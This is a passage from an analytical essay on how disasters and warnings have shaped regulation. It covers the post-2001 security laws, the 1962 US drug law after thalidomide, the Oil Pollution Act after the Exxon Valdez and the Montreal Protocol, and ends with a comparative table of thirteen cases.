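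The government did respond well to one warning. In December 1999, Jordan arrested 16 people for planning bombings, and a customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. The story dominated television news for a week. The FBI shared information it normally kept to itself, and even local police and airport managers received warnings. It helped that people were already nervous about computer failures at the new year. When the CIA's director warned of an attack in the summer of 2001, most of the information was secret, the press said little, and agencies did not mobilise as they had in 1999. This supports Birkland's view that public attention matters, though the 1999 alert lasted only weeks and the review of border security it prompted produced few improvements.

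### The laws of 2001 to 2004

Congress passed four major laws in response to the attacks, all by large majorities. Where the House and Senate passed several versions of a law, the table shows the most informative recorded vote.

| Law | Signed | House | Senate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | 26 October 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | Wider surveillance powers and more sharing of intelligence |
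| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 19 November 2001 | 410–9 | 100–0 | Created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), with federal screeners at airports |
| Homeland Security Act | 25 November 2002 | 295–132 | 90–9 | Merged 22 agencies into a new department |
| Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act | 17 December 2004 | 336–75 | 89–2 | Created a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre |

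Much of this had been proposed years earlier. The Clinton administration had asked for some of the wiretapping powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but Congress left them out of its 1996 terrorism law. Officials had repeatedly considered taking airport checkpoints away from the airlines. A commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001, and a congressman had introduced a bill to create one that March. Members of Congress had proposed a director of national intelligence in 1992. As Kingdon would predict, the attacks opened a policy window for existing proposals.

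Remedies were not adopted automatically just because they were ready. Bush at first opposed a new department, and according to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), he accepted it only under political pressure. The intelligence reform took more than three years, and passed after the 9/11 Commission had published its recommendations and victims' families had lobbied for them.

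In the aviation law, Congress also ordered the FAA to issue its cockpit rule without first asking for public comment, as the FAA's *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) explains. A week after the attacks, the Los Angeles Times' *Government Moving Quickly to Find More Secure Cockpit Doors* (2001) had reported that airlines might balk at a cost of about $50,000 per aircraft. Without a comment period, the airlines lost the stage of rulemaking at which they had helped to weaken and delay the Gore Commission's measures. More than 6,000 aircraft had to have stronger doors by April 2003.

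### How well the laws matched the danger

The Congressional Research Service (2004) listed the weaknesses that the hijackers exploited. Screening was lax and allowed small knives, cockpit doors were weak, few flights had armed guards, and airlines told crews to cooperate with hijackers. The FAA and the military also had no plan for suicide hijackings. As written, the new aviation law addressed most of these weaknesses.

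It is less clear how much the federal screeners achieved. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers knew the system's weaknesses better than most terrorists would, but these results make it hard to claim that a federal workforce had solved the problem Yeoman described.

The PATRIOT Act removed much of the legal barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators, which had been one of the failures before the attacks. Other parts of the act had little to do with terrorism. It gave investigators national authority to search a home and tell the owner later, and in 2013 most requests for such searches concerned drugs and fewer than 1 per cent terrorism.

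Of the reforms, the Department of Homeland Security was the worst match for the failures the attacks exposed. The FBI and CIA, whose failure to share information had mattered most, stayed outside it. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, became part of it, although Birkland finds little in the attacks to justify the move, because the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably good. He thinks FEMA was too weak politically to resist. The reorganization also took disaster preparedness away from FEMA, and Congress returned it in 2006 after the poor response to Hurricane Katrina.

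### Cockpit doors and air marshals

In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared stronger cockpit doors with air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, to estimate whether each was worth its cost. They assumed that without new security, an attack like the one in 2001 would happen once a decade and kill 3,000 people, or 300 a year on average. They divided the annual cost of each measure by the number of deaths it would prevent each year.

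They assumed that checks before boarding would remove half the risk, and that doors, marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew would each remove a third of the other half, or about 16.7 per cent of the total. Doors would save 50 lives a year at a cost of $40 million, or $800,000 per life. Marshals were on perhaps a tenth of the flights at risk, so they would save only 5 lives a year at a cost of $900 million, or $180 million per life. American regulators normally accept between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

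The equal division is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Even if marshals were the only measure that worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved. A better objection is that hijackers don't know which flights have marshals, so a few marshals might deter attacks on many flights. Stewart and Mueller reply that nobody has shown this effect. Passengers' willingness to fight back costs nothing, and it increased on the morning of the attacks, as soon as people on the fourth aircraft heard about the others.

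The first calculation also left out economic damage. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, included it, citing estimates of up to $200 billion for the 2001 attacks. They calculated that marshals would be worth their cost only if attacks that would otherwise succeed occurred more than twice a year. A second barrier, which protects the cockpit when pilots open the door during a flight, would be worth its cost with one such attack every 200 years. The marshals received money almost at once, but Congress did not require the cheaper barriers on new airliners until 2018, and the FAA did not issue the rule until 2023.

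Locked doors have a serious disadvantage that these estimates omit. Defense Daily's *How Cockpit Inaccessibility Adversely Affects Air Safety* reported that Australian investigators were examining pilots' and cabin crews' concerns about them. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the doors would take three years to save that many people in the United States. The doors would still be cheap after subtracting such losses, but less so than the figure of $800,000 suggests.

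Spending on homeland security as a whole is harder to defend. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the increase over ten years at more than $1 trillion, including indirect costs such as passengers' delays. They calculated that, to be justified, the spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year that would each do $100 million of damage. The number is so high partly because they chose a small attack as the unit. The damage prevented would total about $167 billion a year, so preventing five attacks on the scale of 2001 every six years would also justify the spending, but that is still far more attacks than anyone has reason to expect.

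They also found that the department sometimes ranked targets by adding points for likelihood, vulnerability and consequences, instead of multiplying the probability of an attack by the loss it would cause. A target that nobody would attack could therefore rank above one that terrorists were certain to choose.

Eller and Gerber argued in *Contemplating the Role of Precision and Range in Homeland Security Policy Analysis* (2010) that Mueller's approach to protecting possible targets was an inadequate basis for policy. A broader objection is that terrorism is political coercion, so a government's defences also provide deterrence and a sense of justice, which are hard to price. The Cato Institute's *Bathtubs Terrorists Overreaction* accepts this but points out that the same argument would support any counterterrorism policy, however wasteful. With cost-benefit analysis, voters can at least see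 how much extra they are paying for those benefits. This reply is sound, although Mueller is affiliated with Cato, a libertarian think tank.

A comparison with Britain also suggests that the United States spent more on security than the threat required. Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) quotes Mueller and Stewart's claim that Britain spends proportionately much less than half what the United States does, even though it may face a greater internal threat. But Britain had not suffered an attack on the scale of those in 2001, and its government already had decades of experience with terrorism in Northern Ireland.

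### The invasion of Iraq

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 after the ruling Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden. Whatever its later failures, that war was directed at the organisation responsible for the attacks, unlike the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

The Bush administration argued that the attacks had shown the danger of waiting for threats to develop. It said that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, might give chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to terrorists, who could kill far more people than the hijackers had. Officials also emphasised reported contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In October 2002, Congress authorised the war by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, in a resolution that referred repeatedly to the 2001 attacks. In a *Washington Post* poll the following August, 69 per cent of Americans thought it likely that Saddam had been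 personally involved in the attacks. The next month, Bush said there was no evidence of this.

If Iraq had possessed such weapons and been willing to share them, the invasion would have addressed a real danger, though not the one the attacks had revealed. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on attacks. United Nations inspectors had been searching Iraq since November 2002 and had asked for several more months. Giving them that time would have tested the claim with much less harm and expense than invading.

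The proposal to remove Saddam predated the attacks and addressed an older problem. Congress had made his removal official American policy in 1998, and several people who later held senior posts under Bush had publicly called for it that year, but they had not persuaded any president to invade before the attacks. The attacks probably made the war politically possible, because the public was frightened and the administration could present Iraq as part of the same threat. This was a framing contest of the kind Boin and colleagues describe, but the officials in power used the crisis to argue for drastic change instead of defending existing policy.

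The war killed about 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. It also gave al-Qaeda a new place to fight, and the group's Iraqi branch later became Islamic State. Mueller and Stewart's trillion-dollar total excludes the cost of the war, so it greatly understates what the United States spent in response to the attacks.

### Why the institutions lasted

The TSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the office of the director of national intelligence all still exist in 2026. Congress created them by statute, which it had not done for Project Impact, and they quickly acquired staff, contractors and congressional committees with an interest in their survival. A security fee that passengers pay on each ticket covers part of the TSA's budget. The airlines had resisted stricter screening, but they no longer had to run the checkpoints and so had little reason to want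 the old system back.

Downs's account of fading attention fits this case badly. He expected people to lose interest in problems that hurt only a minority, but after 2001 many Americans thought they could be the next victims. New plots also kept reminding them of the danger. A passenger tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, British police uncovered a plan to destroy airliners with liquid explosives in 2006, and another passenger hid a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Each led to new checks at airports.

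Fear of blame probably also helps explain why the air marshals survived such unfavourable cost estimates. A politician who cuts a security programme gets little credit for the money saved but will face harsh criticism if an attack follows. Mueller and Stewart think politicians exaggerate this risk, because voters have often accepted restraint after an attack, but few politicians have been willing to take it.

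Some powers did end. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions because members worried about civil liberties. It renewed them repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice in 2015. The last of the temporary provisions expired in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension.

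## Thalidomide, the Exxon Valdez and the ozone hole

Much of what Congress passed after September 2001 had been waiting for years, as had much of the American drug law of 1962, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. These three reforms offer some support for the idea that an event leads to strong rules when a remedy is already waiting, but less than people often suggest when they cite them as proof. The pending drug bill was mainly about prices, the oil-spill bill had already failed after several earlier disasters, and governments had planned the ozone talks before scientists announced the hole.

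### The sulfanilamide poisonings

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation routinely say new statutes follow crises or scandals. American drug law is a standard example. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. No law required the company to test it for toxicity. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995).

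By then most people in the field thought the 1906 food and drug law was obsolete. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the parties had settled most of their arguments about a replacement, but Congress had stalled. The deaths hastened the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it.

Legislators added that requirement because of the poisonings. It was not in the bills Congress had been considering since 1933. The case only partly fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, because the bill was ready but its most important drug provision was new. A simple rule evidently doesn't need years of preparation if it can be added to an existing bill.

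### Kefauver's bill and Kelsey's review

The 1938 act left large gaps. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, and it did not have to prove that the drug worked. American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* adds that companies routinely sent new drugs to doctors to try on patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly out of concern about prices. His 1961 bill would have made companies license patented drugs to competitors after three years and prove that their drugs worked, since patients were paying high prices for some that did little. The bill did not have enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, and in June 1962 a committee weakened it severely.

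Meanwhile, Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, had been reviewing Kevadon, the American brand name for the sedative thalidomide. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* recounts that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. Kelsey thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more data. Each request restarted the 60-day review period. After reading a report that some British patients had suffered nerve damage, she also asked whether the drug could harm a fetus. In November 1961, a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer later withdrew its American application.

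Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, but for Americans it was close to a near-miss. About 20,000 Americans took the drug in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial, but investigators identified only 17 affected babies in the United States.

The German discovery alone did not revive Kefauver's bill. Eight months later, on 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's front-page story about Kelsey, which Kefauver's staff had reportedly brought to him. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* credits news reports about her with arousing public support for stronger regulation. The Senate unanimously passed a revised bill in August, and the law President Kennedy signed on 10 October lacked most of the original provisions on prices.

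### A law about a different problem

The best-known part of the 1962 law requires companies to prove that a drug works. This did not address the injury that had alarmed the public, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Companies already had to demonstrate safety, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* confirms, and Kelsey had used that safety requirement to keep the drug off the market.

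Other parts of the law addressed the thalidomide case more directly. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, so one could no longer reach the market because a reviewer missed a deadline. Doctors generally had to obtain patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs. Companies also had to report serious side effects after approval, according to Global Health NOW. These provisions would have protected at least some of the 20,000 Americans in the trial.

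*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of the drug laws, argues that more animal testing could have missed the danger, because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. This is a good reason not to rely on those two species, but researchers soon reproduced the defects in rabbits, and the objection does not weaken the case for consent or for reporting side effects.

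The FDA used the proof-of-efficacy rule to remove about a thousand older medicines from the market. The rule also made trials more expensive. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that this harmed patients more than the useless drugs it kept away would have. His critics replied that the number had started to fall before 1962. The law passes the tests of enforcement and durability, but its result on aim is mixed.

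Britain and West Germany had no bill like Kefauver's waiting. Britain set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and doctors began reporting suspected side effects to it on yellow cards, a system that *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* traces to the thalidomide disaster. But companies did not have to cooperate with the committee, and Parliament did not pass a comprehensive medicines law until 1968. West Germany had more victims than any other country, yet it did not pass a law requiring full proof of safety and efficacy until 1976. The comparison suggests that a waiting bill can bring a law years sooner, but that a country can act without one. The United States also had the advantage of an agency that already reviewed new drugs.

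### Fourteen years of oil-spill bills

The deadlock over American oil spills was about who should pay for them. Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina chaired the House committee responsible for shipping, which approved a bill in every Congress from 1975 on. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) describes the main idea, which hardly changed. A shipowner would pay for the damage from a spill up to a limit, and a fund financed by the oil industry would cover the rest.

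The main obstacle was preemption, the question of whether the federal law should override state laws. Most House members wanted one national system, so that victims, shipowners and insurers would all know the rules. Senator George Mitchell of Maine and his allies wanted states to remain free to impose stricter liability and run their own funds. The House passed a bill in five Congresses, and the Senate passed its own version twice, but they never agreed on a text.

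Several disasters failed to end the deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. In December 1976, the tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed a bill the following September by 322 votes to 59. In March 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons off France, but the Senate did not act until ten days before its session ended that year, too late to negotiate with the House. In 1980, public attention moved to toxic waste after the discovery of buried chemicals at Love Canal in New York. Congress created a fund to clean up such sites but dropped the oil-spill provisions from the same law.

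These failures are strong evidence against the simplest version of the ready-remedy claim. The problem was familiar, the text was finished, and large majorities in the House supported it. Specialists can finish a proposal without settling the dispute that keeps it from passing.

### How the deadlock broke

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, published by ITOPF, which advises shipowners on spills, ranks the spill only 36th by size among those from tankers since 1967. The *Exxon Valdez* released about a sixth as much as the *Amoco Cadiz*. But it was the largest spill in American waters at the time, and television showed dying birds and sea otters on a previously clean coast.

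Jones had introduced his latest bill eight days before the Exxon Valdez spill, according to *30 Years Ago*, a history by NOAA, the federal ocean agency. On 23 and 24 June, three more ships spilled oil in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas. At that time, the main federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million, while Exxon had already spent over $200 million in Alaska.

Even so, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 that June to keep the preemption of state liability laws. The House passed its bill in November by 375 votes to 5, but conceded on preemption in negotiations with the Senate (Donaldson 1992, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*). Both chambers approved the compromise unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990.

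Other things had changed besides the spill. Mitchell had become Senate majority leader in January 1989, and Congress had already approved a tax to finance the fund, on condition that the rest of the law passed by the end of 1990. A compromise might have come without the *Exxon Valdez*, but the spill probably did decide the matter, because the committee's vote in June suggests that the House was not about to give in on its own.

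The new law raised the limit on a large tanker's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of the ship's internal volume, according to Environment Hawai`i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. The limit did not apply in cases of gross negligence, and states could demand more. The fund could pay up to $1 billion per spill.

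### Double hulls

The Oil Pollution Act also required tankers to have double hulls, a requirement Jones did not mention in his history of the earlier bills. A double-hulled tanker has an inner shell a few metres inside the outer one, so a rock can tear the outer shell without reaching the oil. The United States had proposed double bottoms at an international conference in 1973 without success. As with the drug law of 1938, a stalled bill finally passed with a measure that had not been part of the original debate.

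The requirement applied to large tankers ordered after 30 June 1990. Older single-hulled tankers of at least 30,000 gross tons had to leave American trade at the age of 28 in 1995, and at 23 by 2000. From 2010, the law excluded nearly all single-hulled tankers, although those with a double bottom or double sides could continue until 2015 if they were young enough. Single-hulled ships that unloaded at an offshore port or in designated areas at sea could also continue until 2015. Environmental Defense, a campaign group, says that Congress made late changes to the timetable at the oil industry's request.

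In November 1990, the United States asked the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, to adopt a similar rule. Its members adopted one in 1992. Shipowners who wanted to carry oil to the United States, the largest importer, would have needed double hulls anyway, which probably made the international rule easier to accept.

The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) estimated that double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings and reduce the volume of oil spilled in such accidents by two-thirds. These accidents accounted for about 70 per cent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges, so total spillage would fall by a little under half. The extra cost was about 10 cents a barrel. But Congress had chosen the double hull before anyone had written suitable design rules for it, and some new double-hulled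 ships had poorly divided tanks. These ships would spill about twice as much oil on average as better designs, and a few could become unstable while loading.

Oil spills in American waters fell before the double-hull rule could have had much effect. From 1973 to 1990, tankers and barges caused 18 spills of more than a million gallons, or about one a year. From 1991 to 1995 there were none. If such spills had continued at random at the earlier rate, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1 per cent. The rule did not force any single-hull vessels out of service until 1995, so the National Research Council gave more credit to higher liability, stricter inspections and shipowners' fear of the cost of a spill.

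The worldwide decline in tanker spills also began earlier. More than half of all large spills since 1970 happened in the 1970s, according to ITOPF's records. The number of spills over 7 tonnes fell from 358 in the 1990s to 181 in the 2000s and 63 in the 2010s, while the oil trade grew. The rate has changed little since then, averaging about seven a year this decade (ITOPF, 2026). Double hulls probably contributed to the later decline but cannot explain the earlier one.

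The act still meets all three tests. Coast Guard inspectors enforced the phase-out, the rules addressed both unpaid damage and how easily a grounded tanker could spill oil, and the rules remain in force.

### Ozone before the hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and safe to handle. That stability lets them drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

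Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the process many thousands of times.

This warning was based on chemistry, and there had been no visible disaster. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, as did Canada, Norway and Sweden. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants were cheap. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. They also agreed to resume talks on binding limits and aimed to finish in 1987.

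British scientists announced the ozone hole in May 1985. They had found that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Countries had already adopted the Vienna Convention and set 1987 as the target date for a treaty, although AI Impacts lists the convention among the results of the discovery.

### Whether the hole produced the treaty

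According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the negotiators working on CFCs argued about the slow, worldwide loss of ozone that existing models predicted, and set the ozone hole aside. They did so because the models had not predicted the hole, and scientists were still debating whether chlorine, unusual winds or solar activity had caused it. His book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) rejects the popular story that governments banned CFCs because the discovery of the hole frightened the public.

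The dates support him. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole from Chile that month, and their evidence that chlorine was responsible became public only after the signing. The terms also look like a compromise over a long-term risk. The treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and cut it in half by 1999, although American officials had estimated that stabilising the amount in the atmosphere would require a cut of about 85 per cent.

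But Benedick could observe what delegates discussed more easily than what worried them. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made delegates more willing to act as a precaution, even though they left it out of the formal talks. This is plausible because the discovery had received wide publicity. The hole may have made the treaty stricter or easier to sign, but it did not start the negotiations or set their deadline.

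### When DuPont changed its position

Some accounts say the Montreal Protocol was possible because DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had already developed profitable substitutes. Others say the treaty forced DuPont to develop them. DuPont changed its position twice, and the accounts often treat the two changes as one.

In September 1986, a year before the treaty, DuPont stopped opposing international controls and supported a limit on CFC production. It had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s but had largely stopped work on them around 1980. In 1986 it said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market. DuPont also had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty, since American rules alone would have left its foreign competitors free to sell CFCs.

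DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only on 24 March 1988, six months after the treaty. Earlier that month, its chairman had told senators that the evidence did not justify stopping. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont reversed itself nine days later. The main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners reached commercial production only around 1990.

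The substitutes were therefore known before the treaty but not ready to sell. If a "ready remedy" means a product that companies can already buy, the Montreal Protocol is evidence against the claim, except for spray cans. But the negotiators had a forum, a timetable and a manufacturer's estimate that substitutes were feasible, and this was apparently enough for them to agree on a gradual reduction.

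### Later tightening

The Montreal Protocol made it easy for governments to do more later. Two-thirds of the members can speed up the reductions for chemicals already on the list if they account for enough of the world's consumption, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. But adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

| Meeting | Main change |
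|---|---|
| London, 1990 | An end to CFCs by 2000, and a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | An end to CFCs in developed countries by 1996, and limits on HCFCs, less harmful temporary substitutes |
| Montreal, 2007 | A faster end to HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Limits on HFCs, later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The hole influenced these decisions more clearly than it influenced the original treaty. By 1990, scientists had shown that chlorine caused the hole, and governments replaced the treaty's 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out less than three years after signing it.

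Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, partly because it restricts trade in the listed chemicals with non-members. Members have eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. Enforcement is imperfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. In 2022, a scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

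## What predicted a strong response

The Montreal Protocol still limits CFCs almost forty years after governments signed it, whereas no influenza treaty followed the pandemic of 1918. The table compares these two cases and eleven others on the three tests and on nine features that might explain why some responses were stronger. Each row scores one response, because an event can lead to several. Fukushima, for example, led to strict rules in Japan but only a voluntary plan at the IAEA. A question mark means that people dispute the score or that the evidence for it is thin.

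| Event (response scored) | Enforced / aimed / lasted | Deaths; sudden harm | Cause; culprit | Ready remedy | Expert body | Affected industry | Harm across borders | Public distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 (British and US measures) | No / partly / unclear: advice and small grants | 17 to 100 million?; yes | Unknown; none | No | Yes, but only national | None | Yes, worldwide | Low?, muted by wartime press |
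| Thalidomide, 1961 (US drug law) | Yes / partly / yes: FDA approval, but centred on efficacy | Thousands of infants, few American; no | Agreed; drug firms | Partly: a bill on prices | Yes, FDA | Opposed | Yes | High?, of drug firms |
| TWA 514, 1974 (reporting system) | Yes / yes / yes: immunity binds the FAA | 92; yes | Agreed; domestic | Yes: United's programme | Yes, FAA | Cooperated | No | Low |
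| Recombinant DNA, 1974 (NIH guidelines) | Yes? / yes / yes: only grants at stake | None; no | Risk uncertain; none | Partly: written in months | Yes, NIH | Scientists led | No | Some, in Cambridge |
| *Argo Merchant*, 1976 (liability law) | No / no / no: no law until 1990 | None; yes | Agreed; shipowner | Yes: the House bill | Yes, Coast Guard | Wanted one national law? | No | Some? |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 (NRC and INPO) | Yes / yes / yes: rules and insurers | None measurable; yes | Agreed in months; domestic | Partly: the navy's model | Yes, NRC | Joined in, fearing closure | No | High beforehand |
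| False nuclear alarms, 1979–80 (US fixes) | No outside check / partly / unclear | None; yes | Agreed; the military | Yes for equipment only | Only the military | Military policed itself | No | Low? |
| Ozone hole, 1985 (Montreal Protocol) | Yes / yes / yes: trade limits, later tightening | None visible; no | Hole unexplained at signing?; many makers | Partly: substitutes not yet on sale | Yes, UN environment agency | DuPont backed limits | Yes, worldwide | Some? |
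| Chernobyl, 1986 (notification treaty) | Narrowly / partly / yes: binding, no inspectors | About 30 at first, thousands later?; yes | Agreed; foreign to most | Yes: IAEA guidelines | Yes, IAEA | Bore little cost | Yes | High, of Soviet officials |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 (Oil Pollution Act) | Yes / yes / yes: Coast Guard inspects | None; yes | Captain or hull?; domestic | Mostly: a stalled bill | Yes, Coast Guard | Resisted parts | No | High, of Exxon |
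| September 2001 (aviation law) | Yes / mostly / yes: doors and screeners | Nearly 3,000; yes | Agreed; foreign | Mostly: older proposals | Yes, FAA | Shed an unwanted job | Little | Low: trust rose |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Japan's rules) | Yes / yes / yes: no restart without approval | Few from radiation?; yes | Agreed; domestic | Partly: foreign standards | Yes, but too close to industry | Bore heavy costs | Little | High, of regulator |
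| COVID-19 (rules to prevent the next pandemic) | Not yet / partly / too early | Over 7 million; no? | Disputed; perhaps foreign? | Partly: vaccines, no sharing deal | Yes, WHO, but weakened | Wary of sharing? | Yes, worldwide | High, of health officials |

Seven of the thirteen responses pass all three tests, though two of them pass only if the tests are applied leniently. The NIH could enforce its guidelines only through grants, and the aviation law did not address some of what went wrong in 2001.

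If some events with one of these features drew no strong response, and others drew one without it, the feature is neither sufficient nor necessary. It can still make a strong response more likely, just as smoking causes lung cancer although many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

### Death toll

A high death toll was neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong response. The two deadliest events, influenza and COVID-19, did not lead to one. Strong responses followed four of the six events with no identifiable deaths at the time, but only three of the seven with identifiable deaths.

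Within a field, more deaths probably do make a strong response more likely. United's crew missed the mountain near Dulles and the FAA changed little, but six weeks later TWA 514 hit it and the rules changed. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and led mostly to prosecutions, whereas the attacks of 2001 led to four major laws. Deaths seem not to matter across fields partly because historians usually write about a harmless event only if it led to some change.

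Economic damage may predict a strong response better than deaths do. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, studied 13 major Swiss floods between 1848 and 2020 and judged that three of them, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, had changed the basic approach of national policy. Those three killed 50, 8 and 6 people, while floods that killed 27 in 1910 and 16 in 2000 changed little. But the three did the most economic damage of the 13, between 1.3 and 2.8 billion Swiss francs each in modern money. Three floods picked at random from the 13 would have a 1 in 286 chance of being the three with the most economic damage.

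The evidence is weaker than it looks from that number, because Glaus and colleagues knew how much damage each flood had done when they decided which ones had changed policy. The 2005 flood is a doubtful case, since federal agencies had already published the new approach in 2001. Only that flood received unusual attention from newspapers and parliament, so attention does not explain why policy changed after the other two.

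All three floods struck when an organised group was already pressing for a different policy. Before 1868, for instance, the Swiss Forestry Association had blamed floods on deforestation, but politicians had long ignored it. This supports Birkland's prediction about organised groups.

Severity also mattered in the United States. *Local adaptation policy responses to extreme weather events* (Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray, 2020) compared 15 cases and found that communities adopted policies for future disasters only after a high-impact event. Rosbach, in *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy*, explains that this means an event with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. The comparison used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers score how fully each case meets each condition, from 0 to 1, and look for combinations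 of conditions that go with the outcome.

A high-impact event was not enough by itself. Communities that leaned Democratic acted if the media also covered the event intensively, and communities that leaned Republican acted if they had recently had other unusual weather. Most of the new policies were modest, such as levees and tornado shelters, and none aimed to cut carbon emissions. There were only 15 cases, and even four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations, so a different set of storms could easily have produced different results.

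### Ready remedy

The liability bill that followed the *Argo Merchant* spill failed even though its text was ready. The House passed it by a large majority, but the two chambers disagreed about state laws. Congress did pass a separate law on tanker safety in 1978. After Fukushima, governments also turned down a fully drafted Swiss amendment on reactor safety.

The recombinant DNA warning is the best example of success without a ready remedy. Scientists developed their containment scheme after calling for the pause, and the NIH made the scheme a condition of funding. Japan also wrote its reactor standards after the accident, although it could borrow from other countries' standards.

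Having a remedy ready predicted the speed of a response somewhat better than its strength. Congress passed the aviation law about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and governments adopted the notification treaty five months after Chernobyl. The NIH took nearly two years to issue its full guidelines, and Japan took more than two years. But utilities created INPO in nine months without an existing proposal, while Congress needed seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill to pass a bill it had been discussing since 1975.

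### Cause, culprit and trust

Agreement about the cause was neither enough to produce a strong response nor necessary for one. Investigators quickly established who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, but airport and border security barely changed. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without agreeing on what caused the ozone hole, though they did broadly accept the older theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

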